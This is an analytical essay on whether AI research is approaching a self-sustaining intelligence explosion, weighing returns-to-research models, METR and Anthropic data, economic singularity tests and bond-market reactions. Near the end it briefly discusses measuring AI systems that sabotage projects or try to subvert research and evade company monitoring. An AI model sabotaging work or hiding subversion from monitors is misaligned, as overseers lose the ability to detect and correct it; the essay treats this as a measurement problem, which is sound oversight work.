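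growth rate = c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

where c is a constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth gradually fades.

Assuming that E is proportional to A is natural when software gets cheaper to run, but less certain when a new model is more capable and no cheaper. In that case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that greater capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

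### Tenfold in seventeen months

For their example, Chan and colleagues average the estimates from three subfields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before (1/1.31).

They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on how fast better software has been reducing the computing power needed for training. Growth becomes ten times faster after log<sub>2</sub>(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round this up to 9 and add up the shrinking intervals:

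4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks. The next table compares this case with two others that start at the same speed. In the last column, λ is 0.81 and β is unchanged.

| Doublings of software quality | Months needed if r = 1.39 | If r = 1 | If r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 15.6 |
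| 5 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 30.3 |
| 9 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 75.1 |

An observer would need some time to tell the three cases apart, because after three doublings the fastest is only five months ahead of the slowest. The gap grows to almost five years after nine doublings.

The formula can't be right for long, though. If the intervals kept shrinking at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, two months after the tenfold mark. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits. Reaching the tenfold mark depends on how much software can improve before then. It requires software about 370 times as good as today's on the same hardware, and nobody knows whether such software can exist.

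The example also leaves out the sudden increase in research labour that full automation could bring. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If effective labour suddenly rose a thousandfold, the formula with λ at 1.40 would make progress almost 16,000 times faster overnight. That is hard to believe, and Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have tested such models only where growth was a few per cent a year.

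### How well do researchers know r?

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates behind the example. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the 90% intervals for the three subfields are about 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The evidence favours acceleration after full automation, but two of the intervals include values below 1, so it is also compatible with progress fading in those subfields.

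When growth is steady, the gains from extra labour exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software quality by that of research labour. If software quality doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, r is 1.5. But companies were also using far more computing power during those years. If one of the software doublings came from the extra computing power, r is only 1.

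Growing computing power can bias estimates of r upward. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains when it doesn't. An estimate of r that counts the whole improvement as software progress will be too high for a future in which software keeps improving but the chips stay the same. In the simple steady-growth case, an estimate of 1.2 falls to 1 if a sixth of the measured software progress was due to computing power, and an estimate of 1.9 falls to 1 if almost half of it was.

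Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better use of software tools. Some advances may also need one exceptional researcher whom no number of average ones can replace, so increasing researchers' ability could help more than increasing their number by the same proportion. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in a field, which could bias their estimate of r in either direction.

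The λ of 1.40 is doubtful for another reason. Any value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated work among the frictions that slow research. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, reaching the tenfold mark would take about 23 months instead of 17. Anthropic's surveys fit a high λ even less well. If effective labour had really risen 12-fold, progress should have become about 32 times faster with a λ of 1.40. Staff probably overrated their productivity, but shortages of computing power could also have kept their extra work from producing results.

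### Before full automation

The test with r applies only to fully automated research, which no company has achieved. Anthropic recorded no research work in August 2026 that AI did without any human involvement. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates the company's data and finds it plausible that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. But the last tasks to be automated may be the hardest, and there is little data on which tasks those are.

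*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote with seven other economists, contains a test that also works for partial automation. It uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

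The return to research, r, is the same λ/β as before. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation the other two elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition for sustained acceleration reduces to r > 1. While people still do much of the work, a 1% improvement in software probably raises total research effort by less than 1%. With r at 1.39, the product of the other two elasticities must be more than 0.72 to sustain the acceleration.

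METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong this loop was at Anthropic over the year to October 2026. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, it rose about 6.3-fold in the year. With β at 1.01, further progress became about 6.5 times harder. To offset this without more staff or chips, AI would have had to speed up research 6.5-fold, but METR's estimates imply a speedup of about 1.8-fold. On a log scale, which is the right one for comparing elasticities, that is about a third of what was needed. If Anthropic's software improved at twice the usual rate, the share falls to about a sixth.

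This calculation combines numbers from different studies, and the loop may have been stronger by October than its average over the year. Still, it shows that a doubled pace can be far from self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues judged, based on work by Cunningham and his co-authors, that the threshold is near but not yet reached.

In a note published by METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe their numerical estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They write that an acceleration could start and then stop because data or computing power runs short, or because AI gets better at research without improving much at anything else. They do not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

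### A 49% result

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the usual formula treats research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could, in principle, do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power.

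The share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available both limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and a company has unlimited AI labour. People still have to do the other half, and with Tadepalli's value for how poorly one task substitutes for another, total research output can't exceed about six times what the staff would achieve alone. If AI can instead do every task but the company's chips supply only as much labour as its human staff, output can at most double.

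Tadepalli therefore derives two ratios, and both must be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

When the level of technology rises by 1%, the work AI does per unit of computing power rises by η%, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The parameter σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily some tasks can replace others. In this model, AI never does every task. The important quantity is how fast the human share shrinks, which researchers can already estimate.

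Tadepalli measured capability by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long different research tasks take, and estimated the returns to capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Using existing estimates, he put the returns to efficiency at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). He then repeatedly drew random values for all the inputs and found a self-sustaining explosion in 49% of the draws. Efficiency was weaker than capability in 80% of the draws.

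The 49% reflects uncertainty about the model's inputs and assumes the model itself is right, so it is not a forecast. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, and adding those limits could only lower the figure. Tadepalli thanks Chan, Davidson, Cunningham, and Whitfill's co-author Cheryl Wu for their comments, so the result is also not independent of the other work in this debate.

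More usefully, Tadepalli estimates that knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Current estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest.

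Tadepalli's result can be close to 50% even if the loop at Anthropic is now far too weak to sustain itself, because his ratios describe the strength the loop would approach if recent trends in capability and efficiency continued. The estimate from METR's figures describes the loop as it was in 2026, when people still did much of the research.

### Chips and waiting time

Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) deals with one of the limits that Tadepalli leaves out. AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and even a million automated researchers can't run more experiments than the available chips allow. This limit matters less if tests on tiny models show what will work on huge ones, because a company can then run many small tests. If only tests close to full size are informative, extra researchers will spend most of their time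 waiting.

More efficient software doesn't remove the problem, as Chan and colleagues explain in a note. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a given model. Each experiment then needs half as much computing power, but a company can also train a frontier model that is effectively twice as large. If useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, the company can run only as many as before. Whitfill and Wu's limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion in that case. However, researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones in some areas, and AI may find better ways to do so.

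Time could limit the acceleration even with plenty of chips. Toby Ord's *The dynamics of intelligence explosions* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite, examines in theory how the time between rounds of research affects an explosion. In the 17-month example, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, but a frontier training run now takes three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, most of the gains would therefore have to come without a full new training run. Companies can improve an existing model after its initial training, and better algorithms can shorten the runs themselves, but nobody knows how much either method can help.

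METR's inspectors saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But they said they were not confident in this conclusion and that their understanding of these limits had changed several times during the assessment.

### A threshold that observers can miss

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1, even with very few cases. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI. Its recursive reproduction number measures the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research against the rate at which progress gets harder. If this number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger effects in later development cycles.

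The paper's main conclusion is that AI development can cross this threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. The threshold also isn't tied to any particular level of ability. As a simplified illustration, suppose the best model has been gaining 7 points on a benchmark index every six months when the loop starts to amplify itself. The next gain is 7 points, and each one after that is 1.1 times the one before. After a year the best score is 0.7 points above the old trend, far less than the usual margin of error for a single model. After two years it is 4.5 points above.

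The lack of clear acceleration so far is only weak evidence against the claim that AI recently began to speed up AI research enough to sustain the acceleration. The chance of seeing no clear acceleration yet might be 90% if AI crossed that threshold within the last year, and close to 100% if it never did. That gives a Bayes factor of about 0.9, which should hardly change anyone's mind. The same evidence is strong against bolder claims. If AI had crossed the threshold two years ago and each six-month gain had been 1.5 times the last, progress should now be about five times as fast as it was then, and public scores rule that out.

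Visible acceleration isn't proof of feedback either, since rapid progress can have other causes, as it did with reasoning models in 2024. Companies also learn from one another. In the paper's model with several organisations, shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single company is, so inspecting Anthropic alone could miss the feedback.

### Naam's case and the replies

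In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calculation from METR's figures gives a smaller gap of 3 to 6 times. Naam expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

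Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. Naam used the ECI to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks of about four hours on the same tests, 16 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models could handle reliably in practice.

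Naam admits that the two sets of tasks are different. Researchers may also have given the models harder work as the models improved, which could explain the lack of improvement up to July. But the data are strong evidence against the idea that AI was close to doing long research projects alone. They are weaker evidence about acceleration, because METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI helping people, and a researcher can work much faster even with an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes.

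Naam also argues, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that each increase in ability should add less speed than the last, that faster progress should require exponentially more money and computing power, and that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating. METR's November report weakened the last point, because the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models had departed from their trend.

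The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found diminishing returns. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but calculate that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. To rule out an explosion after full automation, they would also have to show that r is below 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, β is 1.01, so ideas get harder to find quite quickly, but progress still accelerates because the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

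The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam and thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI is good at, because a persistent system can find many gains that people haven't had time to look for. He points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Naam also expects superhuman AI in fields where a computer can easily check every answer, including parts of programming. They disagree about how much of AI research can be checked this way. It is easy to check whether code runs faster or training costs less, but not whether a research question is promising. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at open-ended research.

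METR's report led several forecasters to expect full automation sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of superintelligent AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says it would surprise him if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development down. He also warns that people who now treat 2027 as the baseline are overreacting. Noahpinion doubts that the intelligence explosion is the right thing to argue about. One reason, given in the blog's earlier introduction to Naam's essay, is that AI is improving so fast that it will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

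## Do the economy and financial markets show a break with the past?

Most figures on the speed of AI research come from AI companies or from inspectors they let in. Government statisticians measure productivity and wages whether or not AI is at a turning point, and an investor who lends money for thirty years profits from being right rather than from making AI look powerful. Economic and financial data mainly concern transformation, the claim that AI will remake society beyond its own industry. The drawback is that economists can take years to recognise even a large shift in productivity.

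### Nordhaus's seven tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) is the best-known search for explosive growth in such data. The economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean that progress in computing pushes the economy past a boundary after which growth keeps accelerating. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to his 2017 draft, yet the growth of the whole economy did not speed up. Nordhaus's explanation is that food, houses and haircuts also take labour, energy and materials, so whether growth accelerates depends on how easily information can replace these.

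Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the price of information halves relative to other prices. If the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much information relative to other goods (2<sup>1.5</sup>) and spend 1.4 times as much on it. As the price keeps falling, the fast-improving sector comes to dominate spending, and overall growth rises towards that sector's rate. If the elasticity is 0.5, people buy only 1.4 times as much and their relative spending falls by 29%. The slow sectors then come to dominate spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, and better computers eventually make almost no difference to growth.

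Nordhaus checked which case fits American consumers, using 89 categories of spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink as a share of spending, so the elasticity was below 1.

Unlimited growth also requires easy substitution in production, with machines and software replacing workers. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes Nordhaus's simulation of such an economy. The number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, even though the rate of innovation never changes.

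How slowly this happens follows from the standard formula behind such models:

capital income / labour income ∝ (effective capital per worker)<sup>(ε − 1)/ε</sup>

With an elasticity ε of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2. At 10% a year, technology alone would take about 24 years to raise effective capital tenfold, which would multiply the income ratio by 10<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.6. Capital's share of national income would then rise from a third to 44%. Businesses would also buy more machines, which would speed this up, but an economy heading for a singularity could still look fairly ordinary for decades.

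From models of this kind Nordhaus derived six tests of production to go with the one of consumer demand.

| If a singularity is approaching | Reason | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | Fast-improving sectors come to dominate consumption | No |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Improving machines do more of the work | No, it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Owners of machines earn what workers used to earn | Yes, but slowly |
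| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | Computers make up more of what firms invest in | No |
| The capital stock grows quickly relative to output | Firms pile up cheap machines | No |
| Computers and software take over the capital stock | They improve fastest | Yes, but slowly |
| Wage growth accelerates | Each worker has ever more capital to work with | No |

Futurism reported that two of the seven conditions were met, but even those two gave little support to the idea of a coming singularity. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* notes that capital's share was rising only modestly, and according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus's tests suggest that no singularity will come before 2100.

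Nordhaus's data end years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they are strong evidence that no economic singularity was under way in the mid-2010s but weak evidence about 2026. His tests are also designed to detect machines replacing labour across the whole economy. He mentions the other route, a feedback loop in which knowledge helps to produce more knowledge and growth explodes if the returns are high enough. Chan and colleagues study this loop. Nordhaus set it aside partly because productivity growth had not accelerated, but a loop confined to AI research might not raise national productivity until late in the process.

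### A newer scoreboard

Nordhaus wanted economists to monitor the evidence over time, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does something similar. It tracks labour productivity, or output per hour worked, because this must rise if output grows while hours stay the same or fall. It also tracks real interest rates and the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain.

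A robot might sell for a dollar, with 50 cents going to the owners of the factory that made it, 20 cents to the factory's workers and 30 cents to parts suppliers. If 20 of those 30 cents go to the owners of the parts factories and 10 to their workers, owners receive 70 cents in all and the adjusted share is 70%. A share close to 100% would mean that machines were making machines with hardly any human labour. This could happen in robotics or chipmaking long before capital's share of national income moved much, so the measure should give earlier warning than Nordhaus's version.

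### Who uses AI, and who earns from it?

The share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, according to Census Bureau survey figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The survey question did not change over that period. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by March 2031. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which is still getting steeper at this stage, and on that curve firms would reach the halfway point around the end of 2029. Either pace would be fast by the standards of earlier technologies, but neither suggests that AI adoption by American businesses departed from its earlier path in 2026.

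Larger companies are further along in using AI agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate the benefits. But a firm counts towards the 37% whether AI raised its earnings by 0.1% or doubled them, so the gains among those firms could have grown even though the share did not.

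In software, some of the gains from AI are lost between writing code and getting people to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. A test based on coding activity would therefore show a much larger change than one based on downloads.

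Spending has grown much faster than use. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Reuters, citing a single source, reported in August that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. OpenAI's rate was over $40 billion that month, according to The Business Times, and nearly $70 billion in late September, according to Axios, which cited unnamed sources. The two companies' combined annual revenue rate was therefore between a seventh and a fifth of what the other four planned to invest. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and serve other customers too.

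AI laboratories' revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers pay for the product and can stop. But the total is still well under 1% of US output, which exceeds $30 trillion a year. Investment in data centres is large enough to affect the national figures, since an extra $315 billion of construction and equipment equals about 1% of US output. Some of that money buys imported chips, which add nothing to US output, but the rest raises growth even if the finished data centres never make anyone more productive. Faster output growth in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of transformation unless it continued after the building boom levelled off.

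### Slow offices and fast laboratories

Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap between what AI can do and what it changes. In their account, a new method has to become a usable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to rebuild their work around it. Factories gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which took decades. Laws, habits and the consequences of mistakes limit the speed of these later stages, so doubling a model's capability doesn't double the speed at which it spreads.

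The 2026 adoption figures fit this argument well. They are also consistent with an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can automate its own research without having to persuade customers or wait for a regulator. In May 2026, when about a fifth of American firms used AI at all, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

National statistics would barely show even a very large rise in AI researchers' productivity. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leading companies pay 10,000 researchers a million dollars each a year and AI makes all of them ten times as productive. If statisticians counted all the extra work at the old price, it would add $90 billion, or about 0.3% of US output. Ordinary revisions to the growth figures can be that large.

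The reply defends the proposition about feedback against the slow adoption data, but anyone who says that the wider economy will lag behind an explosion can't then cite a surge in business use as proof that one has begun. It also doesn't answer most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about transformation. A superhuman research system might design a thousand drugs in a week, but doctors would still need time to find out whether patients who take them live longer. To get around this, believers in an explosion have to argue that sufficiently capable AI would remove the delays, for example by building its own factories or replacing slow firms with new ones. Today's models can't do that, so their adoption record is little evidence of whether more capable AI could.

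### Why lenders should react first

Financial markets might avoid the delay, because today's prices depend on what investors expect to happen. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the best price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, the return on a safe loan after inflation. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes the rate up. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make all shares worthless and a higher interest rate reduces the present value of future profits.

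The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and ρ is impatience, including the chance of dying. θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1 and ρ is 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year lifts the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

Uncertainty makes the effect much smaller, because people save mainly for futures in which they are poor. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that consumption grows by 30% a year for the next ten years and a 50% chance that it grows by 2%. Average growth is 16%, but with θ at 1 the ten-year rate rises by only about 6.4 percentage points. If the chance of 30% growth is 10%, the rate rises by about one point.

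In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put forecasts of AI into a model of this type. In the model, transformative AI has an 85% chance of bringing 30% annual growth and a 15% chance of causing human extinction. The table shows how much each forecast should have added to the 30-year real rate in January 2023, when they wrote the post.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
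|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, based on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no rate had ever exceeded 5% in the inflation-linked bond data they had collected from several countries. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. But the model can't be used to tell whether investors are hopeful or afraid, because raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% moved the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

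There is some evidence that real interest rates rise with expected growth, but it is limited. In data on inflation-linked bonds, Chow and colleagues found that the ten-year real rate was about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra percentage point of expected growth. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and no country in the data had expected growth close to 30%.

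### Are bond traders thinking about AI at all?

Chow and colleagues argue that interest rates could reflect expectations about superintelligence even if hardly anyone who trades government bonds has a view on it, because a few well-funded investors would be enough to move them. They estimate that if rates should be three percentage points higher, people who bet against US government bonds could gain about $1 trillion, and they note that Paul Christiano has written publicly about making such a bet. But the bet can lose money for years before it pays, and it offers no gain to an investor who expects AI to kill everyone overnight.

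This weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that if transformative AI were coming within ten years, there would be a 40% chance that traders had noticed and pushed rates up. Low rates would then be 60% likely if the claim is true and nearly 100% likely if it is false. The Bayes factor is 0.6, which lowers a probability of 12% to about 8%.

Deficits are a more serious problem because a government that borrows heavily competes for savings and raises interest rates, whatever investors think about AI. The 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. It was about 2.5% at the end of 2024, according to Federal Reserve data, a rise of 0.9 points since 2022. That rise is close to what a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add, but federal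 deficits of more than 6% of output could explain it just as well. The level of rates can therefore be evidence against an explosion that investors regard as likely and close, but it can't distinguish a 10% chance from no chance.

### Thirty model releases

There is no reason for a deficit to change direction each time an AI company releases a model. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) therefore studied how bond yields move around these releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 revision covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. According to the argument from saving, long-term yields should rise if a release makes rapid growth or extinction look closer.

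Bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. The average drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted for about six weeks. It began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, to see how often chance would produce such a result. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that the probability was about 4% for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 13% for windows of 30. A test that makes no assumption about how companies time their releases gave 8% and 15%.

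The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided by how forecasts changed around them. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 of the release dates and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, with a corrected probability of 0.7% for the shorter windows. The first version of the study used releases from 2023 and 2024. Yields also fell around the 2025 releases that suggested faster progress, so the result has passed a modest test on new data. However, the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, moved little more than it would have around random dates. If the releases contained important news about AI, Nvidia's investors might have been expected to react too.

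In the simplest economic model, the fall means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that is 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly probability. Investors are unlikely to have cut their growth expectations by more than half in response to three years of AI progress. A change in the chance of extinction can't fully explain the fall either. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless after extinction, so such a change should affect them equally, but their relative prices changed.

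In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig question whether falling yields are bad news for growth. They argue that if AI raises growth, the government collects more tax and its debt becomes safer, so lenders accept a lower return. On this account, yields respond to AI partly because investors worry about deficits. But changes in the price of insurance against a US government default were mostly what would be expected around randomly chosen dates, which is some evidence against this explanation.

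The market's reaction may also depend on the kind of model released. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which their makers keep on their own servers, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible explanation is that investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few owners.

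Caleb Maresca has modelled that concentration of gains, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. In his model, AI enriches shareholders, while holders of safe bonds may lose the value of their labour and so want to save more. The safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it would only dampen the rise in rates, because the newly rich would have most of the money and no need to save. They also conceded that rates might not rise if AI kept inventing new goods that people badly wanted, since an extra dollar would then stay valuable even to the rich. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a related objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing.

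If bond prices do respond to model releases, traders are paying attention to AI, and inattention is a poor explanation for low rates. That would strengthen Chow and colleagues' case that markets expect no explosion soon, but only if their theory of saving is right. In Maresca's model, yields at every maturity barely react even when AI spreads very quickly, so a trader who was sure an explosion was coming might still lend to the government for thirty years at roughly today's rate.

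## Which observations would confirm or refute the claim, and by when?

An indicator is useful only if believers and sceptics expect clearly different values for it. An interest rate that would stay near today's level with or without an explosion wouldn't show whether one is coming. Both sides must agree on a threshold and a date before the result comes in, so that the losing side can't move them. People outside the AI companies should be able to take the measurement, and it should be hard to raise the number without changing what it measures.

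The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is a poor test of whether AI development is at a decisive turning point. People who believe the claim and people who doubt it could both expect the share to rise, and nobody said in advance what level would confirm or refute it. Anthropic also measures the share itself, and a model can raise it by writing longer programs.

### What one good indicator is worth

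Suppose a reader gives a turning-point claim a 30% chance of being true, and she and her opponents have agreed on an indicator. In this invented example, the indicator has a 50% chance of appearing by the deadline if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The Bayes factor is 0.5/0.05, or 10, if the indicator appears, and 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, if it doesn't.

If it appears: 3/7 × 10 ≈ 4.3, a probability of 81%

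If it does not: 3/7 × 0.53 ≈ 0.23, a probability of 18%

The chance that it appears is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 18.5%. She will therefore probably end up somewhat less convinced, with a small chance of becoming much more convinced.

Now suppose a company can produce the same result by training its models on the test, so that the chance of seeing it when the claim is false rises from 5% to 25%. The Bayes factor falls to 2, and the result raises her probability only to 46%.

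### Early signs and late ones

A leading indicator moves before the change it signals, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Building permits rise before construction does, while unemployment often keeps rising after a recession has ended. Models' scores on AI research tasks are a leading indicator, because a model has to be able to do a job before a company can hand it over, and productivity in the rest of the economy is a lagging one.

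Leading indicators give people time to act, but they produce more false alarms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes automation from "automatability", the point at which AI could improve the technology on its own at least as well as human researchers do, at the same cost. A company could reach that point and still employ its researchers, because new methods spread slowly or the law requires people. The paper cites Jack Clark's May 2026 forecast of a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously will exist by the end of 2028. If no company lets a system try, it will be hard to tell whether he was right.

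### Fourteen things a company could count

Six months before the paper on the intelligence explosion, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics for AI companies, governments and outside researchers. Five come from experiments, such as testing models on research tasks or ordering an AI system to sabotage a project and seeing whether the company's monitoring catches it. Two come from staff surveys. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI's work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The other four describe the organisation, including how many researchers it has, how it divides its computing power, and which actions it lets AI take without human approval.

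The metrics are meant to be used together, because each can mislead alone. The number of researchers at a company could rise even as it automates its research, until the last tasks are automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that human labour should become more valuable before full automation, since each person achieves more with AI's help. Time records can change because the company has new priorities. A count of subversion attempts misses any that go undetected.

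Companies are also least willing to share some of the most informative data. They already publish benchmark scores, which help sell their products, but figures on AI's role in major decisions would reveal their strategy, and figures on defects and sabotage would embarrass them. The paper therefore suggests that governments collect such data confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

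OpenAI has released one such figure. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for another six months. The increase shows that OpenAI changed how it works, but not whether the final share was 5% or 50%.

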